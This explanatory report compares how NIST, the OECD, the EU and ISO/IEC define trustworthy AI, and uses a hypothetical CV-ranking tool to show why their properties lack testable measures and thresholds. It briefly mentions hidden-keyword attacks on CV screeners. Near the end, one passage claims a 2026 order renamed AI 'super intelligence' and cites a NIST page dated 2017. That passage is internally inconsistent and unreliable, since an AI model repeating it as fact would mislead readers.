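# Trustworthy AI: how NIST, the OECD and the EU define it, and how to turn the definitions into testable requirements

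## What it means to call an AI system trustworthy

Governments and standards bodies use the phrase "trustworthy AI" for AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. Each body also lists the qualities it means, such as safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. US officials call these qualities "characteristics", the OECD calls them "principles" and the EU's experts call them "requirements". This report calls them all "properties". The lists overlap considerably but are not identical, and most entries are too general to check a particular system against. An organisation that builds or buys an AI system still has to decide what "trustworthy" means in its own case and how to check whether the system qualifies.

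The phrase "trustworthy AI" entered official documents quickly. In May 2018 a committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, agreed to convene experts to draft principles for AI. A month later the European Commission appointed its own High-Level Expert Group on AI, made up of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. The group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) followed in May, and in June the G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. Part of the motive was commercial. In the preamble, the OECD's member governments describe trustworthiness as a key factor in whether people adopt AI, and hope to make it "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

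In a 2020 Act, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, to write a risk management framework for AI. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 and is now revising it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write worldwide technical standards, and they work jointly on those for information technology. Their vocabulary standard on this subject is *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022). CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write standards that the European Commission requests to support EU law.

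These documents bind people to very different degrees:

| Text | Kind of document | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary framework | An organisation may adopt all of it, part of it or none |
| OECD Recommendation | Political commitment | Not legally binding; the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best |
| EU expert group's guidelines | Voluntary guidance | No legal consequence for ignoring them |
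| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law | Companies that breach its requirements face fines; the duties take effect in stages |
| ISO/IEC vocabulary | Technical standard | Voluntary, unless a contract or a law refers to it |
| CEN-CENELEC harmonised standards | Technical standard with a legal effect | Voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites one, following it creates a presumption that the law is met |

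### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the attitude of a person who relies on someone or something. Trustworthiness is whatever makes that reliance deserved, and a system can have it even when nobody trusts it. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) make the same distinction in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*. They place the EU guidelines on the trustworthiness side because the guidelines set conditions for a system to meet, whereas research on users examines when and why people trust. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that some researchers use "trustworthiness" for an attribute of the system and others for the user's perception of it. A questionnaire that asks staff how trustworthy they find a tool measures their perception, so its results are evidence about trust.

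Hiring provides an example of undeserved trust in AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), each participant saw five candidates for a job and picked three to interview. Four were equally qualified men, two white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was a weak candidate added to hide the purpose of the study. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommended candidates were all of one race, participants followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. They were recruited online and had no real vacancy to fill, so the 90% is a poor estimate of how often people in a real personnel department would do the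 same. But the same participants chose evenly without recommendations, so it is hard to attribute the result to their own prejudices.

Recruiters also withhold trust where a tool has earned it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test produced recommendations, and managers could overrule them. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to hire against the recommendations more often ended up with worse hires on average. Some of their exceptions may have been good ones, since a manager can know things that a test misses. On average, though, the overruling did harm, and the economists conclude that bias or error often lay behind it. (The technology was a job test, not a modern AI system, so the study is better evidence about managers than about today's tools.)

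Haritz and colleagues use the standard terms "overtrust" and "undertrust" for these two failures, and "calibrated trust" for confidence that matches what a system can and can't do. Calibrated trust requires both a sound system and good communication about it. If nobody understands a sound system, people will accept it blindly or reject it outright, and good communication about an unsound one only produces unwarranted confidence. NIST expects that better risk management will enhance trustworthiness "and in turn, cultivate public trust". That may well happen, but the managers in the job-test study are a reason not to assume it.

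### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer advertises a post and receives 400 CVs. It has bought a tool that compares each CV with the job description, scores it from 0 to 100, and shortlists the 20 highest-scoring applicants. A recruiter reads those 20 CVs and decides whom to interview. The recruiter could open the other 380 but has little reason to. Under the EU AI Act, the company that developed the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the employer is the deployer. *BiasLab* (2026) notes that the Act classifies AI systems for recruitment and for filtering candidates as high-risk. Binding requirements therefore apply to them.

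Tools of this sort are common. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite surveys of US personnel professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for such work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) covers a similar real system, a recruitment platform where recruiters can search CVs by hand, take matches proposed by an AI system, or combine the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer between men and women than the AI-only lists.

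The employer wants to get through a large pile of applications quickly, miss few good people and avoid lawsuits. It has reason to worry about missing good people, since 88% of executives in an earlier survey that Wang and colleagues cite agreed that qualified candidates get screened out because their CVs don't match the job description exactly. The recruiter presumably wants a shortlist worth reading and some indication of why a given person is on it, because the recruiter will have to defend the choice to a hiring manager. The provider would like a fixed test that it can pass once and show to every customer, and would rather not publish how the scoring works. Regulators want evidence that they can inspect without taking the provider's word for it.

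What applicants want is less of a guess, because Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 US job seekers. Each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems whose features the researchers had set at random, which let them isolate the effect of each feature:

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a respondent picks it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
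| A human decides, in place of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Respondents valued re-review no more when the system made more mistakes, which suggests that people want an appeal partly for its own sake and not only to correct errors. If so, a provider can't satisfy the demand for an appeal by improving accuracy. Respondents valued the bias audit least, although New York City's law on hiring tools requires one. This doesn't make audits a mistake, because an audit protects groups and each respondent was choosing for one person. The results are also stated preferences about systems shown on a screen. Still, a regulator and an applicant could each find that the same tool lacks something the other hardly cares about.

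### The ISO/IEC definition

The vocabulary standard defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the two organisations' joint committee on information technology, this definition came from an advisory group that collected material on trustworthiness from across the standards world between December 2018 and September 2019 and distilled its common elements. It had to suit information technology in general, and ISO/IEC's notes extend it to services, data and whole organisations, which is why it contains so little detail. In the notes, ISO/IEC explain that the properties that apply depend on the context, and list fifteen examples, from accountability to usability. The list omits fairness, which NIST, the OECD and the EU's experts all include. A fuller standard on the concept, ISO/IEC 31303, has reached the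 draft ballot stage.

The definition is useful because it ties the word "trustworthy" to evidence. A provider can't satisfy it by being well-meaning or popular. But it leaves two large questions open.

One open question is whose expectations count. The OECD defines stakeholders as everyone involved in, or affected by, an AI system, "directly or indirectly". ISO's general risk management standard, as quoted in the *Stakeholder* entry of the EU's railway agency (ERA), also includes people who only perceive themselves to be affected. Under either definition, all 400 applicants are stakeholders in the ranking tool, as are the recruiter, the employer and the provider. Their expectations conflict, and the definition of trustworthiness has no rule for ranking them. It also doesn't require expectations to be reasonable. If applicants have learned to expect silence after a rejection, a tool that never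 explains anything meets their expectations. The employer could have excellent records showing that the tool halves the time to fill a post, but that evidence would make the tool trustworthy only to the employer.

The definition also leaves open what it takes to verify that an expectation has been met. Under its notes, verifiability includes measurability and the ability to demonstrate something by objective evidence, but they don't specify who does the checking, by what method, or how good a result has to be. ISO/IEC's earlier *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) doesn't settle how good a result has to be either, because it expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of definitions from the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, separates verification (the system was built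 right) from validation (the right system was built). Verification gives assurance only that a product conforms to its specification. If the specification for the ranking tool is "place applicants in the order that past recruiters would have chosen", a tool that passes verification will reproduce whatever past recruiters did wrong.

### Names, definitions and measures

People can agree or disagree about trustworthy AI on three levels: the name of a property, its definition, and its measure together with a threshold. A measure is a procedure that produces a number or a yes/no answer about the property, and a threshold is the value at which a system passes or fails. People who agree on one level may still disagree on the next.

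Agreement comes most easily on names, but even there it is incomplete, since the ISO/IEC examples leave out fairness. Definitions differ more, as "bias" shows. The subcommittee's page collects several definitions of it from ISO/IEC documents published between 2020 and 2022. One defines bias as any systematic difference in the treatment of some people compared with others, another as favouritism, and a third as the distance between a model's prediction and a "desired fair prediction". If the ranking tool scores licensed nurses above unlicensed ones for a nursing post, that is bias under the first definition but, to most people, plainly not favouritism. The third definition can't be applied until someone has specified the fair prediction. Small changes of wording can matter as much. When ISO and IEC brought their definition of robustness into the 2022 vocabulary, they changed performance maintained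 under "any" circumstances to performance under "a variety of" circumstances. No real system could meet the older wording, but the newer one is so loose that almost any system could claim to meet it until somebody lists the circumstances.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ISO/IEC definition and works through to specific measures and thresholds. It names eight dimensions, including safety, which it defines as covering harmful outputs and actions, among other things. For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, one of its measures is the rate of unsafe actions. A system with a rate of 0.20 or above gets 0 out of 4 for safety, however well it does on the other safety tests. A critic could accept safety as a dimension, its definition and the measure, and still think that one unsafe action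 in ten, which is below the threshold, is far too many. The ISO/IEC definition would not settle that dispute, and Raza and colleagues say their framework still needs to be tested in real deployments.

A testable requirement needs a measure and a threshold, so that two assessors would agree whether a system meets it. "The ranking tool shall be fair" is not testable. Adding a definition of fairness helps, but the assessors would still need to know which applicants to compare, on what data, and how large a difference the tool may show before it fails.

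## Reading the NIST and OECD lists

Neither NIST nor the OECD sets a threshold for any property on its list. The two lists contain definitions, some advice on testing, and several commitments about what records to keep and what to tell people. Anyone writing requirements for the ranking tool has to read them closely to find the parts that call for something definite.

### NIST's seven characteristics

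NIST's list is in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST took some of the definitions from ISO 9000:2015, a quality management vocabulary, and ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a trustworthiness vocabulary.

| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | Source of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Valid: objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements for its intended use. Reliable: it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | ISO 9000 for validation, TS 5723 for reliability |
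| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | TS 5723 |
| Secure and resilient | Secure: it keeps out unauthorised access and stays confidential, intact and available. Resilient: it withstands unexpected events and changes, and degrades safely if it has to | TS 5723, adapted, for resilience; no standard cited for security |
| Accountable and transparent | Transparent: people who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs. Accountable: no definition | No standard cited |
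| Explainable and interpretable | Explainable: there is an account of the mechanisms by which the system works. Interpretable: people can tell what an output means, given the system's purpose | No standard cited |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system respects norms and practices that safeguard autonomy, identity and dignity | NIST's own Privacy Framework |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Concern for equality and equity, through attention to harmful bias and discrimination | No standard cited for fairness; NIST's own publication on bias |

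NIST uses ISO definitions for the characteristics in the first three rows. Engineers specified reliability and safety for other products long before AI, so standards bodies already had definitions for NIST to use. For the last four characteristics, NIST mostly describes concerns and gives advice. The reason it gives for fairness is that perceptions of it differ between cultures and applications.

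NIST also places accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable", and defines both in the wording of TS 5723. Accuracy is how close results come to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". This definition suits a thermometer better than a hiring system, because an applicant has no true score. Nobody interviews the 380 people below the cut, so nobody learns how they would have done. The provider therefore has to accept some substitute as true, and the definition allows any substitute, including past recruiters' ratings.

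NIST's definition of robustness takes the loose phrase "a variety of circumstances" from the vocabulary, but NIST adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings. For example, if the ranking tool receives a CV in a layout it can't read, a score of zero would harm the applicant, so it would be better to flag the CV for the recruiter.

Safety has little bearing on a tool that ranks CVs, and NIST expects that the characteristics will rarely all apply in one setting. Security and resilience do apply to this tool. NIST treats resilience, the ability to return to normal after an unexpected event, as part of security, which also includes avoiding attacks and responding to them. An applicant who hides keywords in white text at the foot of a CV is attacking the tool, while a job advertisement that draws 4,000 CVs instead of the expected 400 tests its resilience.

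NIST uses transparency to mean being able to find out what happened in a system, explainability for how it reached a decision, and interpretability for why. Suppose an applicant for a nursing post has a CV that scores 41. If the employer is transparent, she can find out that software scored her CV and that only the top 20 went to a recruiter. An explanation would describe the scoring method, such as comparing phrases in the CV with phrases in the job description. An interpretation would tell her what the 41 means, perhaps that her CV doesn't mention the licence the post requires. A provider could describe the scoring method and still leave her with no idea what to change. NIST also warns that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate, secure or fair, although it is hard to check an opaque system for those qualities.

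Privacy includes people's control over what others learn about them, and NIST points out that AI systems can infer information they never disclosed. A ranking tool might in effect infer from a gap in a CV that an applicant had been ill or had a child.

In "fair, with harmful bias managed", NIST separates fairness from managing bias because reducing harmful bias doesn't guarantee fairness. A system's predictions could be roughly balanced between groups while people with disabilities can't use it. NIST sorts bias into three categories and notes that each can occur without prejudice. Systemic bias is present in institutions and society, as when an employer has always hired from the same few universities. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias concerns how people use the information a system gives them. The participants in the CV-screening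 experiment who followed skewed recommendations showed this bias, which a provider would miss if it audited only its training data.

NIST arranges the seven characteristics in a diagram. "Valid and reliable" is the base because NIST regards it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. If the tool's scores are unrelated to how well people do the job, explaining them clearly and storing them securely doesn't help. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them. In the same chapter, NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This seems to conflict with the diagram, because it implies that a bad enough failure in any characteristic would make the system untrustworthy, which gives validity no special position. The two can be reconciled if validity always applies and the others apply only in some settings.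 NIST may intend this but doesn't say so.

### Thresholds and the four functions

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) calls for "human judgment" in choosing both the metrics for each characteristic and "the precise threshold values for those metrics". The executive summary describes the framework as a voluntary resource for organisations of every size, in every sector and for any use. Judgment is hard to avoid with a scope that broad, because no single error rate could suit both a ranking tool and a power station. But two providers can therefore follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

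NIST is more definite about how to test accuracy. The test set should be clearly defined, realistic and representative of the expected conditions of use, and the documentation should describe the method. The measures should cover false positives (for the ranking tool, weak candidates shortlisted), false negatives (strong candidates passed over), and how well the person and the system perform together. NIST says the results "may" be broken down by segment of the data, so this step is optional. A provider could therefore follow all the advice on accuracy, report one figure for all applicants, and not notice that the tool is much worse at assessing older people.

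The seven characteristics are in the first part of the framework. The second part, which NIST calls the "Core", sets out four functions that describe what an organisation does about them. Govern means setting policies and responsibilities, and it runs through every stage. The other three functions concern particular systems. Map means establishing what a system is for and whom it could harm, measure means assessing those risks, and manage means deciding what to do about them. Saxton (2026) counts 72 items under the four functions in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, an unofficial cross-reference to the framework. One of them, GOVERN 1.2, concerns building the characteristics into the organisation's policies.

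NIST addresses the characteristics most closely in the Measure function, where it asks organisations to evaluate the system on each one and record any they can't or won't measure. A provider that does this for the ranking tool will have a documented result for fairness, but it will have chosen both the measure and the threshold itself.

### The five OECD principles

The OECD addresses most of its principles to "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including organisations that deploy or operate one. Both the provider of the ranking tool and the employer are AI actors. By December 2023, all the member countries and eight others had adhered to the Recommendation. Ministers revised it on 3 May 2024. The earlier wording and the reasons for the changes are in OECD (2024), a report on how governments had carried out the Recommendation.

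The first principle, "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being", is that stakeholders should pursue beneficial outcomes for people and the planet, such as reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments. The revision added environmental sustainability by name. The principle applies to all stakeholders, who by the OECD's definition include the applicants themselves, so the provider will struggle to find a task for itself in it.

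The second principle was previously headed "human-centred values and fairness". The new heading covers respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and includes privacy alongside fairness. The values AI actors should respect include non-discrimination, dignity, data protection and labour rights. In 2024 the OECD added that they should address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, while respecting freedom of expression. It also extended the safeguards expected of AI actors, such as human oversight, to uses outside the intended purpose and to misuse, whether intentional or not. An employer would be using the ranking tool outside its intended purpose if it bought the tool to sort applicants and then used it to decide which of its own staff to make redundant.

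The third principle, transparency and explainability, became broader in some ways and weaker in others when the OECD revised it. Under the 2019 wording, which OECD staff quote in the report, people adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The OECD now asks for plain information for everyone affected, including information about the sources of data, but only "where feasible and useful", a condition that was not in the 2019 principle. It separately asks for information that enables people to challenge an output, but no longer requires that information to be plain. The OECD presents these changes as a clarification, though the new wording is arguably slightly weaker for a rejected applicant.

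The fourth principle is "robustness, security and safety". Systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without unreasonable safety or security risks. The revision added mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. According to the OECD report, this was a response to the debate about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The mechanisms also apply to ordinary uses such as recruitment, where the recruiter should be able to call in a candidate the tool ranked 300th, and the employer should be able to switch the tool off and still fill the post. The revision also added mechanisms to bolster information integrity, which the report defines as people's ability to obtain accurate, evidence-based information from a range of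 sources.

Accountability, the fifth principle, was a single sentence in 2019. The OECD later expanded it by moving two duties there from the fourth principle, which covers robustness and safety, because OECD staff had concluded that both duties apply to all five principles. The first is traceability, which means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions so that somebody can later analyse an output. The second is managing risk at every phase of a system's life. The OECD also changed the risk of "bias" to "harmful bias" and added labour and intellectual property rights to the list of risks.

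### Looking for a duty among the qualifiers

The OECD qualifies almost every specific thing it asks for. Safeguards against misuse should be "appropriate to the context". Override mechanisms should exist "as appropriate", and mechanisms for information integrity "where technically feasible". The risk management expected of an organisation depends on its role, the context and its ability to act. In the fourth principle, the OECD doesn't specify who is responsible. It writes only that "AI systems should be robust" and that mechanisms "should be in place".

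Each of these phrases depends on a judgement that nobody is assigned to make. Suppose the provider decides that explaining a score of 41 would not be useful, because applicants would only use the explanation to game the tool. It can then omit the explanation and claim to follow the third principle. The applicant will disagree, because she would find an explanation very useful. The Recommendation doesn't settle which of them is right, and because it isn't legally binding, she can't sue on the basis of it.

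"Consistent with the state of the art" is a different sort of qualifier, because its meaning moves with the technology. A provider can't defend a crude explanation method from 2019 if much better ones are now in common use. (It also can't be blamed for failing to do what nobody yet knows how to do.)

The looseness is deliberate. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article on the revision, defends non-binding principles by arguing that each government can adapt them to its own circumstances. This has worked reasonably well for governments. The EU and the Council of Europe both took their legal definition of an AI system from the OECD's, and OECD staff found that Israel and the UK had drawn on the OECD principles for their own principles. The looseness helps companies much less. The article also presents the OECD's chosen terms as "actionable, clear standards", which is hard to accept when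 the OECD's own report calls putting transparency and explainability into practice "complex".

### The revision of the NIST framework

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also ordered NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (archived in Georgetown University's AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The instruction is in a section on free speech, whose stated aim is that AI bought by the federal government should reflect truth and not "social engineering agendas".

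NIST repeats the instruction on its website and adds that a revised version is in progress. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have published a draft, so version 1.0 is still the one to use.

Deleting only the terms the instruction names would barely change the seven characteristics, because the chapter that defines them doesn't contain "misinformation", "climate change" or "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion". But an editor who read the instruction broadly could rewrite the sentence on fairness, which NIST explains as a concern for "equality and equity". A provider that copies NIST's wording on fairness into a contract would be wise to cite the version number.

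In May 2024, the OECD added misinformation and environmental sustainability, among other subjects, to its list. The United States, as an OECD member, adheres to the revised text. Fourteen months after the revision, a new US administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and climate change.

NIST continues to build on the existing list. In *Concept Note*, dated 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a "profile" of the framework for critical infrastructure, which is a version of its guidance adapted to that field. The note sets out a plan and invites contributions. The profile will use the characteristics as the framework defines them and help operators state their trustworthiness requirements to developers and suppliers. It will also address needs that are stricter in this field than in most, such as deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output)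 and fail-safe operation. The note's examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks and monitoring systems for industrial plants. The profile doesn't cover recruitment, but Sheh and Stanley promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps", which the general framework mostly lacks, so it may be useful to other providers when it appears.

Searches for these documents may need new terms because their vocabulary is changing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in federal use, and NIST is updating its communications to say "super intelligence". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency updated the day after the order, still used the framework's old name.

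### Both lists applied to the ranking tool

The NIST and OECD lists are fairly useful to the provider of the ranking tool, but neither contains a testable requirement.

| The provider's question | NIST | OECD | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data should we test on? | Realistic, clearly defined test sets that represent expected use | No instruction | How many CVs, and for which jobs |
| Does the tool treat groups fairly? | Manage three categories of bias | Respect non-discrimination and fairness; manage the risk of harmful bias | Which difference to measure, and how large a difference fails |
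| What should a rejected applicant learn? | Information suited to the person's role and knowledge | That an AI system was involved; enough to challenge the result; a plain explanation where feasible and useful | How much detail, and how soon |
| What records should we keep? | The origin of the training data, as an aid to transparency | Traceable datasets, processes and decisions | How long to keep them, and who may see them |
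| How can people step in? | Ability to shut down, modify or intervene | Ability to override, repair or decommission, as appropriate | Who decides, and on what evidence |

The NIST list is more useful for testing than the OECD list, which is better for working out what people are owed. The provider could immediately derive two features from the OECD's third and fifth principles: a notice telling every applicant that software will score their CV, and a log that lets someone reconstruct any score. Both are easy to check once the provider has specified what they must contain.

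Under its third principle, the OECD asks for information that enables a rejected applicant to contest the result, but it doesn't ask that anyone consider her challenge. A provider could follow the principle closely without offering re-review by a human, which the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' survey valued somewhat more than a meaningful explanation.

The lists also don't divide the work between the provider and the employer. NIST says that a developer and a deployer may see the same characteristic differently, and the OECD assigns accountability according to "roles". In this example the provider controls the scoring, but the employer chose to shortlist 20 people. If the employer shortlisted 60, fewer strong candidates would miss out, even with the same software. An accuracy requirement for the tool therefore needs to state the length of the shortlist, which the provider can't set alone.

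Suppose the 400 applicants are half women and half men, and the tool shortlists 8 women and 12 men. A provider that follows NIST will look for the source of the gap in the data, the institution and the recruiters' habits, and record what it finds. One that follows the OECD will treat the gap as a risk to manage if it is harmful. But neither list gives an assessor grounds to fail the tool for shortlisting 8 women and 12 men, or to pass it for shortlisting 10 of each, since an equal split could still be unfair if the women were the stronger candidates.

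## Reading the EU requirements

Of the three bodies, only the EU has turned part of its list into binding law. It began with ethical principles (2018 and 2019), then set legal duties (2024), and is now developing technical standards, most of which are still drafts. Each stage should be more specific than the one before, but an assessor who sees a shortlist of 8 women and 12 men still can't learn from the EU requirements exactly what to check.

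### The 2018 draft and the 2019 guidelines

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft gave trustworthy AI two components. The first was an "ethical purpose", which meant respecting fundamental rights, existing law and core values. The second was technical robustness, because people with good intentions can still do harm if they lack technical skill.

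The final guidelines, published after more than 500 comments, say that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them. Separating law from ethics made it clearer that obeying the law isn't enough. But the group took it for granted that people obey the law, and wrote mostly about the other two components.

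Both versions move from the abstract to the concrete in three steps: ethical principles, then requirements derived from the principles, then questions for assessing a particular system. (The questions later became ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist.) The draft had five principles: do good, do no harm, human autonomy, justice and "explicability", which roughly means that people can understand and question what a system does. The final version has four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group also reduced ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them. Matched by subject, they line up like this:

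| Final requirement (2019) | Draft requirements on the same subject (2018) |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Design for all; non-discrimination |
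| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | Accountability |

Well-being is the only new requirement. It was added when "do good" was dropped from the principles, so the group may have just moved the idea. It is also the only one of the seven requirements that lawmakers later left entirely voluntary, although a requirement would normally be firmer than a principle.

The guidelines offer a rejected applicant more than the OECD principles do. The OECD asks only that she have enough information to challenge the result. The guidelines call for explanations adapted to the person receiving them and, under accountability, for accessible redress. But the guidelines are not binding, so the employer could ignore both requests.

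### The missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, attacked the guidelines as soon as they appeared. In the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, he called trustworthy AI a marketing story invented by industry. He said he and a colleague had spent months drafting "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. His examples were lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the group's chairman asked him to drop the phrase "non-negotiable", and members from industry then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The published text had only "critical concerns".

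This is one participant's account of closed meetings, and he was on the losing side, but the draft is consistent with it. The draft contains "areas of specific concern" in which the use of AI "may breach" an ethical purpose, which is much milder than a prohibition. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also wrote openly of using ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI". In the group's defence, voluntary guidelines can't prohibit anything, and it called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals in separate policy recommendations in June 2019.

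The AI Act has since prohibited one of Metzinger's three examples of red lines, social scoring, whether a government or a company does it. It doesn't cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes. It also doesn't prohibit AI that people can't understand, although it requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Other prohibitions cover practices that aren't among his examples, such as scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases. The original eight prohibitions applied from February 2025. A 2026 amendment, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. So the EU did eventually agree on red lines, but most of them differ from his examples.

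The EU prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance extends this to job candidates. If the provider added a feature that scored applicants' enthusiasm from a video interview, it would be illegal regardless of how well it performed in tests.

### Which of the seven became law

Lawmakers refer to the guidelines in the Act's preamble, but they call the experts' seven requirements "non-binding ethical principles" (*Recital 27*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The Act uses "requirements" for the binding rules on high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15, so anyone searching it for the "seven requirements" will find a different list.

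Recital 27 has its own short definitions but, like NIST's framework, doesn't define accountability. Its definition of fairness is narrower than the one in the guidelines. The guidelines call for avoiding unfair bias in general, whereas the recital mentions discriminatory impacts and unfair biases "prohibited by Union or national law". If the ranking tool marks down graduates of less famous universities, many people would consider that unfair, but it may well be lawful.

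The Act exempts some recruitment systems that perform only narrow tasks from the high-risk duties, but not those that profile people. Scoring a person's CV is almost certainly profiling, so the ranking tool can't use the exemption. Here is what became of each property for a tool like this one:

| Property | Main provisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can oversee the system effectively, override it and stop it | Oversight is law; the broader aim of empowering people is not |
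| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9 on managing risk; Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Law |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 on the quality of data | Data governance is law; privacy mostly remains a matter for existing data protection law |
| Transparency | Article 12 on logs; Article 13 on information for the deployer | Law, but chiefly for the deployer's benefit |
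| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: examine data for bias and take steps against it | Law in part |
| Accountability | Article 11 on documentation; Article 17 on quality management | Law in part |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95 on codes of conduct | Voluntary |

Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and to manage risks to fundamental rights, but they do not define a fair shortlist. An assessor could fail the provider for never checking how its data represent women, although the Act sets no numerical threshold for judging a shortlist of 8 women and 12 men. Discrimination law still applies to the employer, and a court would have to decide whether the gap broke it.

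The Act requires more transparency for the employer than for the applicant. Under Article 13, the system must be "sufficiently transparent" for the employer to interpret the scores. The employer must tell the applicant only that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her. If the decision significantly affects her, she can also ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act gives her no right to have a person reconsider her CV. EU data protection law does, but only if the decision was based solely on automated processing, as is arguably the case for the 380 applicants whose CVs nobody opens.

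Article 14 also covers people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the participants in the CV-screening experiment showed. The provider has to design the tool so that the recruiter can remain aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

As for well-being, lawmakers want the seven principles to be a basis for voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover matters such as energy use. The exclusion carries through to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard of May 2026, which counts damage to the environment as a harm only when it can injure people's health or interfere with their fundamental rights. Electricity wasted by a ranking tool would probably not count.

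Unlike NIST and the OECD, the Act specifies who does what. The provider builds and tests the tool and writes its instructions. The employer follows the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee the tool, and keeps any logs it controls for at least six months. The provider must state the tool's accuracy in the instructions, and can also state the shortlist length for which that figure holds. If that length is 20, an employer that shortlists 5 people can't blame the provider if the figure is wrong.

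### How much is "appropriate"?

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable". Because of that word, some critics have accused lawmakers of confusing trustworthiness with acceptable risk. These phrases resemble the OECD's qualifiers, and for much the same reason: the same articles have to cover uses as different as CV screening, exam marking and border control.

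The EU requirements are still firmer than the OECD's in two ways. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider of the ranking tool might decide that the top 20 must include at least 70% of the applicants whom a panel of experienced recruiters would have shortlisted. Because it has to set that threshold before the test, it can't lower it to 50% after seeing a result of 55%. However, a competitor could choose 50% from the start and call that appropriate too.

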